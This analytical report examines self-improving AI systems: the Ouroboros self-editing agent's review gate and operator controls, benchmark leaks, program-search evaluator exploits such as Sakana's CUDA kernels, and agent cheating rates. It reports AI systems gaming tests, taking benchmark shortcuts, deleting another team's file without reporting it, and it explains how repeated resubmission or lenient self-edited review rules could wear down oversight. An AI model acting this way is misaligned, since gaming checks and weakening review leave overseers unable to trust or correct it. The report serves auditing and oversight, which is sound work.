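*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing an updated agent with a frozen copy under matched conditions on held-out tasks, and reporting costs and any tasks on which the new version does worse. The transfer test meets much of this standard, but it compares only two stages, the first meta agent and one selected from a finished run. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. They could test for it by giving the meta agents from generations 10, 20 and 40 of one lineage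 the same task agent, the same budget and 50 attempts each. If each meta agent did better than the one before, the lineage would still have been getting better at editing, and the sizes of the gains would indicate whether the improvement was speeding up or slowing down.

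## Ouroboros, an agent that changed its own code for 161 days

Ouroboros is a harness that edits itself while it serves users. Its tools, prompts, core code and review rules are in a Git repository, and each commit the agent makes there becomes part of the program that runs its later tasks (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026). Other language models review its edits before they take effect, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine judges edits by a benchmark score.

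Hope is the longest-running copy of Ouroboros that the researchers have documented publicly. It started in February 2026 and had run for 161 days by 6 August. By then it had dealt with about 3,600 people through web chat, voice calls, email and four other channels, and had spent $110,600 on language models. Hope makes some of its self-edits during ordinary work, after a task fails or a user complains. It makes others during tasks dedicated to self-improvement, in which it examines its code, chooses a change and makes it. Finishing one of these tasks can trigger another.

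### The commit gate

To change its own code, the agent edits the files and stages the edit, which means marking the exact differences that will go into the next commit. The staged change then passes through a gate:

1. Automatic checks cover the version number, data boundaries and the size of the code.
2. The system computes a fingerprint of the change, which is a hash like the ones Git uses.
3. A panel of language models reviews the change. If too few of them give a verdict, the result can't count as a clean pass.
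4. The system computes the fingerprint again and stops if it has changed.
5. The system commits the change.

The reviewers judge each change against the agent's "constitution", a file of numbered principles that the harness also loads for every task. One principle is to fix a whole class of errors, not just the case that came up. Another is that every module must have a good reason to exist.

The second fingerprint catches any changes made to the files while the review is under way. Suppose the panel approves a version of `late_fee` that charges the replacement price for a lost book, and another process sets the charge to zero before the commit. The two fingerprints differ, so the commit fails. The agent also can't reuse an old approval, because any new edit cancels it. The fingerprints therefore show that the reviewers judged exactly the text that went into the repository, though not that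 their judgment was right.

The project's May 2026 README, *Ouroboros*, describes a panel of three reviewers and a separate model that compares the change with the whole repository. This model has the best chance of catching a fault like the library's, where one harmless-looking line broke a rule in another file. But it runs only in "max" mode, and the owner can choose "low" mode instead.

### What the agent can't reach

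A launcher and a supervisor start the program and can stop it, and both are separate from the code the agent may edit. If the operator types `/panic`, the supervisor reads the command before the agent does and ends every process. The spending limit is also outside the agent, and the agent's ordinary tools can't raise it. Operators assign tasks, choose models and set budgets through a private channel that requires a login. Messages from the public can't directly trigger a commit or a restart.

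An auditor should check where this boundary lies in the running version. The May README lists both the launcher and the supervisor among the program's parts but calls only the launcher immutable.

Other protections depend on the owner's settings. In "light" mode the agent can't edit its repository. In "advanced" mode it can make ordinary edits but not change the files that govern it. In "pro" mode it can change those too, if the reviewers agree. Because the review rules are in the repository, a panel could approve a change that makes later panels more lenient. The constitution requires an extra review of the plan before the agent changes the limits of review, but language models also do that review.

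The May version also used a language model to check any call to a tool the agent had newly created. If no suitable model was available, the program displayed a warning and allowed the call, though fixed rules still blocked changes to critical files.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found no recorded episode in which the agent resisted a shutdown. In one incident, nearly all the uncommitted files in its working folder disappeared, and a rescue mechanism already in the code started before the operator reset the system. The mechanism worked as designed, but the researchers also treat the incident as a warning that an agent's means of preserving its work may change as it edits itself, so the power to halt or replace it has to be outside the agent.

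Restoring an older version is easier than undoing everything a bad version did. The gate lets the operator return to any earlier reviewed state without a new review. But *EvoUndo*, a study of how well agents recover from their own edits, points out that an edit can have lasting effects that are hard to reverse safely. Hope has 227 MB of stored memory and sends messages to strangers, and restoring older code doesn't retract messages it has already sent.

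### One fix, from complaint to commit

People in public channels noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice. Such complaints go into a list of possible improvements, along with faults the agent finds on its own. Users can't order a change, and the agent decides which items to pursue.

In this case, the agent traced the problem to a code path that could send a message twice. It wrote a guard that blocks an exact copy at the last stage before a public message goes out. The guard passed review and became part of the program that handled later conversations. The agent also recorded the fault as a class of error so that it could recognise a recurrence.

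An auditor could trace this fix through the complaint, the commit and the review, but would need more evidence to show that it works well. A guard against exact copies may let through two messages that differ by one character, and it may block a legitimate second "yes". Hope handled 222,474 public messages, so an auditor could compare the number of duplicates per thousand messages before and after the commit, and check a sample of what the guard blocked.

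Hope found another fault without anyone complaining. Its reviews of its own code kept failing because it sent the model more text than the model could take, though the failures made the model appear to be unavailable. Hope replaced the full text with a shorter selection that favours files many others depend on.

That was a reasonable repair, but the review now covers less. In May, the limit for such a review was about 850,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. At roughly ten tokens per line, Hope's code in August would come to about 1.8 million tokens. A file like the one with `late_fee`, which only a list and a borrowing rule use, would be among the first left out of the review.

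### The record in numbers

Razzhigaev and colleagues published these figures for Hope up to 6 August:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Self-modification commits | 1,085 |
| Share of commits written by the agent | 94.2% |
| Reviewed attempts at a self-edit | 1,522 |
| Recent share of reviews that blocked the change | 63.5% |
| Published code | 175,755 lines |
| Classes of recurring error | 40 |
| Recurrences of those errors | 659 |

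These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate for the agent's edits. Dividing the commits by the attempts implies that 71% of proposed edits got through, but a block rate of 63.5% implies that only 36.5% did. The figures probably cover different periods or count different things. The block rate is described only as "recent", some commits may date from before the agent recorded its reviews, and restoring an old version needs no review. The numbers also come from two sources, a public feed and a redacted export of internal records. They can't be used to calculate a price per edit either, because the $110,600 also paid for conversations.

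The 94.2% is a share of commits and doesn't measure how many lines each one changed or how important it was. People could have written the other commits, which may include some of the most important changes. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 440 hours, or eleven working weeks, to read the code once.

The last two rows of the table could help show whether the agent is improving. The agent is supposed to fix whole classes of error, and each class recurred about 16 times on average. That average doesn't show whether the fixes worked, because most recurrences may have come before them. If the register gives dates, an auditor could count how often each class recurred after its fix and compare that with classes the agent hadn't yet tried to fix.

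### How much an outsider can check

The code of Ouroboros is public, and Razzhigaev has put task records and traces from the benchmark runs online in *Ouroboros benchmark evidence*, so an outsider can open a single task and see what the agent did. Far less is available for Hope. The researchers have good reason to keep its private conversations private, but context from them can enter the agent's non-public reasoning, so the reason for a self-edit could be in a conversation that auditors aren't allowed to read. The benchmarks also used a version from a related but separate lineage, so its history isn't Hope's.

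The reviews need outside checking more than any other part of the record, and the published review figures come from the redacted export. A block rate of 63.5% suggests that the panel isn't just a formality, but it doesn't show whether the objections were correct or how many faults were in the changes that passed.

Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers can share blind spots with the agent. According to the May README, if the owner has an account with only one model provider, the agent's main model serves as one of the three reviewers and a smaller model serves as the other two. If the owner also uses the main model in place of the smaller one, it serves as all three.

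Repeated attempts weaken the gate further. Suppose the panel would block a particular faulty change 80% of the time, and the agent submits it five times with small alterations. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that it gets through at least once is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

A human author can also wear down a reviewer this way, but an agent can do it overnight, so an auditor should look at the rejected versions of a change as well as the one that passed. The system records the model routing and review mode for each reviewed change, so anyone with access can at least identify the commits that had no whole-repository review.

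### Shortcuts and leaked answers

The researchers have already used the benchmark traces to find problems that lowered their own results or changed what the results meant.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Ouroboros, using Anthropic's model Opus 5, tried each task five times and passed 387 of 445 trials, or 86.97%. In one passing trial, the task was to set up a system that publishes files from a Git repository to a website. Ouroboros put content straight into the website's folder without completing the connection between the repository and the website, and still passed the automatic test. The researchers asked the benchmark's maintainers to score this trial as zero, which lowers the result to 86.74%. They found no other trial in which the agent had opened the tests or the solutions.

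Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since announced their own check in *Leaderboard integrity update*. An AI judge will examine every passing trial in a submission. They report that the most common loophole is finding solutions on the internet. Ouroboros isn't among the 18 entries on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard.

The leak in SWE-bench Pro was larger. Each task's identifier contained the hash of the commit that had fixed the issue in the real project, which pointed to the answer. Both Ouroboros and OpenAI's Codex, the harness it was competing against, reached reference solutions through web searches or the Git history. The researchers removed a task from both sets of results if either agent had done so, which left 655 tasks. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists 731 tasks in the public set, so if the researchers started from all of them, they removed about a tenth.

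On those 655 tasks, with the same base model in both harnesses, Ouroboros solved 58.2% and Codex 59.4%. The gap is about eight tasks. The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores tasks that both agents solved or both failed. If $b$ is the number that only Ouroboros solved and $c$ the number that only Codex solved, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}.$$

The result was $p = 0.40$, meaning that two equally good harnesses would differ by at least this much about 40% of the time. For example, values of 41 and 49 would give this result. The correction changed the conclusion that the unfiltered scores had supported.

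Two other faults concerned isolation. Earlier runs on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, used the operator's own home folder, and a repeated attempt could leave files on the real desktop. During development for OSWorld, where agents operate a virtual computer, a reset could change that computer's address while the agent kept using the old one, so parallel runs acted on the wrong machines. The researchers fixed both faults but say full isolation of files still needs a stronger sandbox.

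### The missing comparison

The commit history shows how Ouroboros changed, but not whether the changes made it better. The gate doesn't compare the agent's performance before and after an edit, and reviewers can approve an edit that does nothing. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a different self-editing system in which one accepted change switched on a self-check whose instruction file didn't exist. Another silently removed a limit that had stopped the agent from making the same call more than twenty times.

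The researchers ran the benchmarks on frozen versions of Ouroboros with its evolution switched off, which is the right way to get a reproducible score. But the score measures the whole finished harness, including whatever people designed at the start, and the researchers did not run an earlier version on the same model for comparison.

The main comparison on Terminal-Bench changes two things at once. The strongest rival on the leaderboard at the time, at 83.8%, was Anthropic's Claude Code harness with the model Fable 5, so the difference of three points could come from the model or the harness. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) offers something closer. It tested Opus 5 in Terminus 2, the benchmark's stock harness, and got 84.64%, about two points below Ouroboros. That percentage matches 226 passes in 267 trials, or three per task. Treating all the trials as independent, the standard error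 of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.867 \times 0.133}{445} + \frac{0.846 \times 0.154}{267}} \approx 0.027,$$

or 2.7 points, which is more than the gap itself. The settings may differ too, and they can matter a great deal. GPT-5.5 with Codex scored 83.2% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard and 57.3% on that of Vals AI.

The other results don't settle the question either. On GAIA, Ouroboros scored 78.2% and Claude Code 78.8%, both with the model Sonnet 5. Ouroboros did beat simpler set-ups on CL-Bench, which tests learning over a series of tasks. It scored 0.230, and the same model with earlier interactions kept in the prompt scored 0.196. This is good evidence that its memory system works, but the system could have worked equally well if people had written all of it.

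Ouroboros could have matched Codex whether or not its self-edits helped. Its 58% score would be a large improvement if the February version would have solved 40% of the same tasks, but no improvement if that version would have solved 60%. Experiments on other systems suggest that both outcomes are plausible. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna's average score fell by 9.23 points after it edited its own harness. It had shortened the history of each task so much that the model lost information it needed. The runs then got longer, which Luna treated as a sign of useless repetition, so it cut the history further. *Raven* (2026), by contrast, reports a case in which an evolved harness did better than the original on new tasks from all seven benchmarks, with the same frozen model.

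### How to isolate the effect of the self-edits

Let $H_0$ be the harness before any self-edits, $H_1$ the version after months of them, and $M$ one fixed base model. The effect of the edits is

$$S(H_1, M) - S(H_0, M),$$

where $S$ is the score on tasks that the agent never saw while it was editing itself. *DarwinX* (2026), a study of harness evolution, also keeps the model fixed. This control matters even more for Ouroboros, which can move itself to a new model.

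A copy of the original *Ouroboros* repository from February is still online, but its description already mentions more than 30 rounds of self-editing in the first day, so researchers would have to go back through the history to find the real starting point. That version ran in an online notebook and took messages through Telegram, so they would also have to write a small adapter to connect it to a current benchmark without accidentally improving the agent. They should also separate the commits that people wrote from the agent's own.

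Both versions need fresh runs. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) warns that older results may come from a service or environment that has since changed. The difference between the versions also has to exceed the difference between two runs of the same harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that most earlier comparisons of harnesses had not measured this run-to-run difference.

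The effect may be small. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the choice of harness changed pass rates by at most eight points, while token use varied by a factor of 40. If both versions score about 85%, measuring the difference between them with a standard error of one point would take about 2,550 trials of each, or 29 attempts at each of the 89 tasks. At the $0.89 per trial that Vals AI paid for Opus 5 in the stock harness, this would cost about $4,600. Ouroboros may use more tokens, but even several times that cost would be a fraction of what Hope spent.

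This would measure the value of the accumulated edits. To find out whether the agent also became a better editor, researchers would need a run with a fixed editor, like the one for the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *SelfSearch* (2026), keeping the first agent as the editor lowered the average success rate by 1.7 points with one model and 2.9 with another.

Hope is also a single lineage. Another copy with the same starting code might have met different users, made a bad edit and never recovered. Running several copies, each with the same budget and a separate history, would show how much of the result was luck. Each run could be much shorter than 161 days.

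## Program-search systems whose reported gains were checked

Program-search systems work only on programs whose results a computer can score, which makes it easier to run the before-and-after test that Ouroboros lacks. A language model proposes changes to a program, and the search builds on the versions that score best. Unlike agents that edit their own harness, most of these systems improve a separate program, such as a packing algorithm or a routine for a graphics chip.

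### How a program search works

Circle packing is a common test problem. The task is to fit a fixed number of circles, say 26, into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A search for a good packing program goes as follows:

1. People supply a simple first program and an evaluator. The evaluator is an ordinary program that checks that no circles overlap or stick out, then adds up the radii.
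2. The system picks a stored program and shows the model its code and score, often along with other good programs.
3. The model writes a changed version.
4. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
5. The system stores the result, and high-scoring programs are more likely to become parents in later rounds.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve established this way of working, and there are now many open-source versions.

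Nobody reads most of the programs, so the evaluator has to be correct. In a circle-packing problem, for example, if the evaluator allows a tiny overlap for rounding errors, the winning program may well overlap every circle by that amount. A search that tries thousands of programs has thousands of chances to hit such a flaw, and it then builds on the programs that exploit it.

Luck can also inflate the winning score, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents. Suppose a program's measured run time varies by 2% (one standard deviation) from run to run, and a search times 100 equally fast programs. The best will look about 5% faster than average, so the winner needs a fresh measurement before anyone reports its speed.

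### Sakana's hundredfold speed-ups

Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced its AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips, which run many AI models. A kernel is a program that performs one operation on such a chip. The AI CUDA Engineer translated operations from PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, into CUDA kernels and then used a program search to make them faster.

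Sakana AI said that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch on common operations and up to five times as fast as existing CUDA kernels (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). It also released more than 17,000 kernels, which other programmers could test.

Users soon found problems. *Sakana walks back claims*, Kowatek's repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, who worked at OpenAI, found that Sakana's code was "wrong in [a] subtle way".

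Sakana then confirmed that its system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory. In a number of cases, the flaw let a kernel avoid the correctness check, so it could run fast by leaving out some of the work. The company said the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks too. It apologised, closed many of the loopholes and promised to revise its paper.

Before the announcement, Sakana had already found that some early kernels reused output from an earlier PyTorch run, and it discarded those kernels' results. Finding that exploit may have made the remaining results look more reliable than they were.

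Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary results put the gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. The announced speedup of 10 to 100 times is a gain of 900% to 9,900%, so the corrected gain was roughly a hundredth of the announced one. A kernel that runs up to twice as fast is still useful, so the corrected figure doesn't mean the method failed completely.

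Sakana's revised work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, uses a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel under more varied conditions. Language models also check each kernel for errors before the system runs it. The revised system still produced kernels that beat PyTorch in practical applications.

Benchmark designers can also make cheating harder. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes tighter tests for a benchmark of GPU kernels, after models had gamed the earlier ones. Some models wrote a real CUDA kernel but never called it, and got the answer from a simpler routine. The lab also gives guidance on checking whether a kernel's speed is physically plausible.

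Such a check needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a kernel adds two lists of numbers, each 1 gigabyte long, and writes a third. It has to move 3 gigabytes through the chip's memory. If the memory can move 2,000 gigabytes a second, the job takes at least

$$\frac{3}{2{,}000}\ \text{seconds} = 1.5\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

If the evaluator reports a time of 0.1 milliseconds, the kernel has not done the required computation, even if it passed the correctness test. This check catches only impossible speeds, so it would miss an exploit that cut the measured time from 4 milliseconds to 2.

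A very large speed-up can also be real but come mostly from a weak baseline. Sakana's biggest reported gains included a factor of about 57 for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, a grid of numbers that are all zero except along one diagonal. A general multiplication routine wastes nearly all its work on the zeros, while a kernel written for this case can skip them. If the PyTorch version used the general routine, a factor of 57 is quite possible, but most of it reflects how poorly that routine suited the task. An auditor should therefore check the baseline as carefully as the new program.

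### AlphaEvolve and 1% of Gemini's training time

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The system used Gemini, Google's family of language models, to propose programs. One target was a kernel used in training Gemini. The kernel multiplies large matrices in blocks, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the block size. According to Google DeepMind's white paper, the new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

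The second number is so much smaller because the kernel was only one part of training. Let $f$ be the share of training time that the kernel took before the change. If it now runs at 1.23 times its old speed and nothing else changed, then

$$1 - f + \frac{f}{1.23} = 0.99, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 0.053.$$

The kernel took about 5% of training time. If "23% faster" meant that its running time fell by 23%, the share would be $0.01/0.23$, or 4.3%. Rounding matters more than the wording, since a reported 1% saving could be from 0.5% to 1.5%, making the share between about 3% and 8%.

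Amdahl's law also applies here. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the kernel a hundred times faster, total training time would have fallen by only about 5.3%. A second 23% speed-up of the same kernel would save only about 0.8% of the remaining training time, and a third about 0.7%. To keep saving 1% each time, the system would have to improve other parts of the training process.

Sakana's announcement likewise reported a speedup factor of 57 for one operation but only 1.24 and 1.4 for two complete image-recognition models. The figures for complete models predate the correction and may be too high, but an outsider estimating how much faster AI development will get should look for figures of this kind first.

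AlphaEvolve's result is a real case of AI models speeding up the training of their successors. In the terms used for self-editing agents, though, it supports a claim about the score of one component. A Gemini model that takes 1% less time to train isn't better at finding the next improvement as a result. Google could use the saved time for more training, but that would have the same effect as 1% more computing power.

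According to the white paper, the engineers collected matrix sizes from real use, gave half to the search and kept the other half to test the finished rule. This was a good precaution, because a rule that had merely memorised good block sizes for the first half would have done badly on the second. But Google chose the sizes, ran the tests and measured the training time itself. To repeat the measurement, an outsider would need the kernel, Google's chips and the code that trains Gemini.

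AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are much easier to check. For example, it found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the well-known method from 1969 needs 49. Google published the formulas, and anyone can expand them and confirm that they give the right product. This check doesn't depend on how AlphaEvolve found the formulas or whether Google ran the search fairly.

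Later work has mostly extended the method to new problems. In 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. Tao also wrote that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in their checking code, such as degenerate answers that scored well because the code was too forgiving about approximations. Even specialists writing evaluators for problems they understood left such loopholes, so carelessness alone doesn't explain Sakana's mistake. Other researchers have since used AlphaEvolve to look for better compiler rules.

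Programmers outside Google have also built OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. Outsiders can use it to study how such a search makes progress, but not to check whether AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

### What the edits change

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a program search found a new algorithm or just better settings for an old one, which a final score doesn't show. The study recorded 121 runs of OpenEvolve and three similar systems on six mathematical problems in Python and ten programming-contest problems in C++. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and together they produced 10,672 different programs.

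The researchers sorted the edits into nine types. Each example below comes from one of the runs.

| Type of edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Change a cooling rate, which controls how soon a search settles down |
| Local refinement | Add a bonus to an existing scoring formula |
| Architectural change | Replace a scan of many candidates with a formula |
| Composition | Add a second kind of move to a search |
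| Efficiency | Sort only as much of a list as the program needs |
| Bug fix | Check whether a helper function failed |
| Pruning | Remove the last phase of a search |
| Refactor | Move a definition to an earlier place in the file |
| External dependency | Import a library for numerical optimisation |

A language model labelled every edit, and most edits got more than one label. One of the researchers labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of those edits.

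Tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues found an odds ratio of 3.58 for edits that added or removed an outside library, 1.61 for efficiency edits and 1.55 for architectural changes. If 20% of ordinary edits raised the score, which is odds of 1 to 4, an odds ratio of 3.58 would mean odds of 3.58 to 4, or a 47% chance of raising it.

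The figure of 3.58 is uncertain because it rests on only 104 edits, and external dependency was the one label on which the model and the human did not agree well. The study's main example of such an edit raised the score by 0.991 and imported two libraries. But the code it replaced was three lines long and included an instruction to paste the original program there, so most of the gain probably came from replacing a placeholder with an actual program.

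The refactoring example has a similar problem. Refactoring shouldn't change what a program does, yet this edit raised the score by 9,248 points. It moved a definition above its first use, and C++ code often won't compile when the definition comes later. The parent was probably broken, in which case the edit was a bug fix. Limiting the comparison to edits of parents that already worked would show how much such repairs affect the odds ratios.

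Tuning looks better by another measure, since it was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new record for their run as among edits in general. It often adds the last few points to a score, even though it may seldom introduce a new idea. The study concludes that most gains came from a few types of edit, but it doesn't calculate each type's share of the total gain. Any such split would be partly arbitrary because so many edits have several labels.

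The searches also repeatedly restored code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added matched lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five rounds before. One run changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, later restored the old line, deleted it again and restored it again. The main text describes the matches as identical to the byte, but an appendix indicates that the 30% also includes lines that came back with different numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact repeats may be lower.

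### Replaying the gains and tuning the numbers

Pelleriti and colleagues then tested whether the gains were repeatable. They took 36 programs that had each set a new best score in a search and, for each one, gave a model the original prompt ten more times. The new programs almost always ran, and almost none were identical to the original. Their median score was 76% of the original's.

That figure is easy to misread, because 76% of the score isn't 76% of the gain. If the parent scored 70 and the new record was 100, a replay that scored 76 recovered only 6 of the 30 points. In one of the published cases, the replays mostly fell back to something like the parent program and still scored 96% of the record. To find out how repeatable a breakthrough is, an auditor should subtract the parent's score first:

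$$\text{share of gain recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{replay}} - S_{\text{parent}}}{S_{\text{record}} - S_{\text{parent}}}.$$

The last test measured how much of the progress a much simpler method could have made. A program can be written as $p = s(\theta)$, where $s$ is its structure and $\theta$ is the list of numbers in it that someone could reasonably adjust. In a packing program, $\theta$ might contain a step size, a number of restarts and a cooling rate. The researchers took a program from the middle of a run, kept $s$ fixed and searched only for better values of $\theta$. A language model picked out the numbers, typically six, and an optimiser tried 24 settings, eight at random and 16 chosen using earlier results.

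If $f_{\text{evo}}$ is the best score of the whole run and $f_{\text{tune}}$ is the best score from tuning the one program, the difference

$$\Delta = f_{\text{evo}} - f_{\text{tune}}$$

measures what the later rounds achieved beyond adjusting numbers. In 13 of 15 comparisons, $\Delta$ was zero or negative, so tuning did at least as well as the rest of the search. In the most extreme case, the task was to place points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. The full run reached 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of it reached 0.886.

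In those 13 cases, tuning could account for all of the later gain. It can't account for the earlier gain, because the search had already found the structure that the optimiser started from. The comparison covers only 15 programs, all for mathematical problems. In a larger set of 36 programs, tuning raised the program's own score in 22 cases, left it unchanged in eight and lowered it in six. Scores can fall because the 24 settings need not include the original one.

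The result still casts serious doubt on reading a rising curve as a series of discoveries. Tuning took one call to a language model and 24 runs of the evaluator, so a developer could easily report it alongside the final score, as Pelleriti and colleagues recommend. They also cite work by Gideoni and colleagues in which simple baselines matched elaborate program searches.

The contest problems had a private test set, so the researchers could check the gains by rescoring 30 combinations of system and problem on it. Nine improved on both the public and private tests, nine improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, and 12 showed no change on the private tests. Most of the losses were small, but three were severe. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve, a later system from Sakana, lost 1,610 despite a better public score.

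Fewer than a third of these runs made a gain that carried over to tests the search hadn't seen. A program can overfit in this way without using an exploit, because it can do every task as intended and still fit the public examples better than the problem they came from.

### How often agents cheat

AI agents cheat at very different rates. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

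The differences between the best models are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A test that measured only free space would have given the agent full marks, because the deletion appears only in the record of the run.

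Even the lowest rate matters in a program search, because a search makes many attempts and keeps the best. Suppose that each of 100 proposed programs has a 0.8% chance of cheating, independently of the others. The chance that at least one cheats is

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55.$$

At 4.1% it would be more than 98%. Gray Swan's tasks aren't program searches, so the rates in actual program searches could be quite different. But if cheating scores higher than honest work, the search will select the cheat and build on it.

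Speed benchmarks have the same problem as Sakana's evaluator. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes GSO, which asks models to speed up real codebases and compares their results with human experts'. Up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests didn't catch. The benchmark now also uses a detector that checks patches against a list of criteria.

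People can't read every run, so researchers often have another language model do it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used such a monitor to review the reasoning and actions of the models it tested. It treats the cheating rates it found as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes them, so it doesn't need a model as judge. The resulting count is dependable for the planted shortcuts but doesn't cover any others an agent may find.

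A program search is easier to inspect than these numbers suggest, because an auditor can start with the best program and leave the failed branches for later. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, the best program was typically only six edits from the first one on the mathematical problems and four on the contest problems. An auditor could read those edits in an afternoon and measure the finished program's running time on a separate machine.

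## Anthropic's claim of faster AI research and METR's assessment of it

Checking a claim that a company's research has sped up depends on the company's own records, because an auditor can't rerun the research as they could rerun the winning program from a search. Anthropic published evidence of its faster work in June 2026. That autumn, it let outside evaluators from METR examine internal data for eleven weeks.

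### What Anthropic measured

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in an earlier period, which Anthropic gives as 2024 in one passage and 2021–2025 in another. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so an eightfold rise over the longer period would be the larger gain. The figure counts lines of code, most of which Claude now writes, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

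In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question sensibly excluded the kinds of projects people would not have worked on without AI. But people are poor judges of their own speed. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) recalls a trial in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Anthropic expects the true figure in March was somewhat below four.

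According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the claim, taken literally, would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in each hour, in everything from coding to meetings. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely.

The most striking figure comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

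Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the figure of 52 is a poor guide to how much faster real training would run. Comparing the models is more useful because they all started from the same code. The test resembles a program search, with a fixed goal and an automatic score, so an auditor would want to examine its correctness checks as closely as Sakana's users examined the checks in Sakana's system.

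In another experiment, Claude agents ran a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that they closed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S - S_{\text{floor}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{floor}}},$$

where $S_{\text{floor}}$ is the weak supervisor's own score and $S_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many working hours, but they needed nobody to design the experiments.

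People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The project therefore shows that agents can do research when someone has already defined a numerical score for the problem, but it is weaker evidence that they can choose worthwhile problems themselves.

Anthropic tried to measure that kind of judgement too. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a person took an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the person's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The person had chosen badly each time, so the comparison favours the models. On 127 moments when the person's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20%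 of the time.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Under Amdahl's law, making a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

If coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, the work as a whole becomes $1/(0.5 + 0.0625) \approx 1.78$ times faster. Even if coding took no time, the whole would be only twice as fast.

This calculation treats the factor of eight as a speedup, but Anthropic measured output. If engineers did the same mix of work as before, only 1.78 times faster, they would merge 1.78 times as much code. Since they merged eight times as much, the mix must have changed. Engineers may now spend more time directing coding agents, or have Claude write code that they would not have written before.

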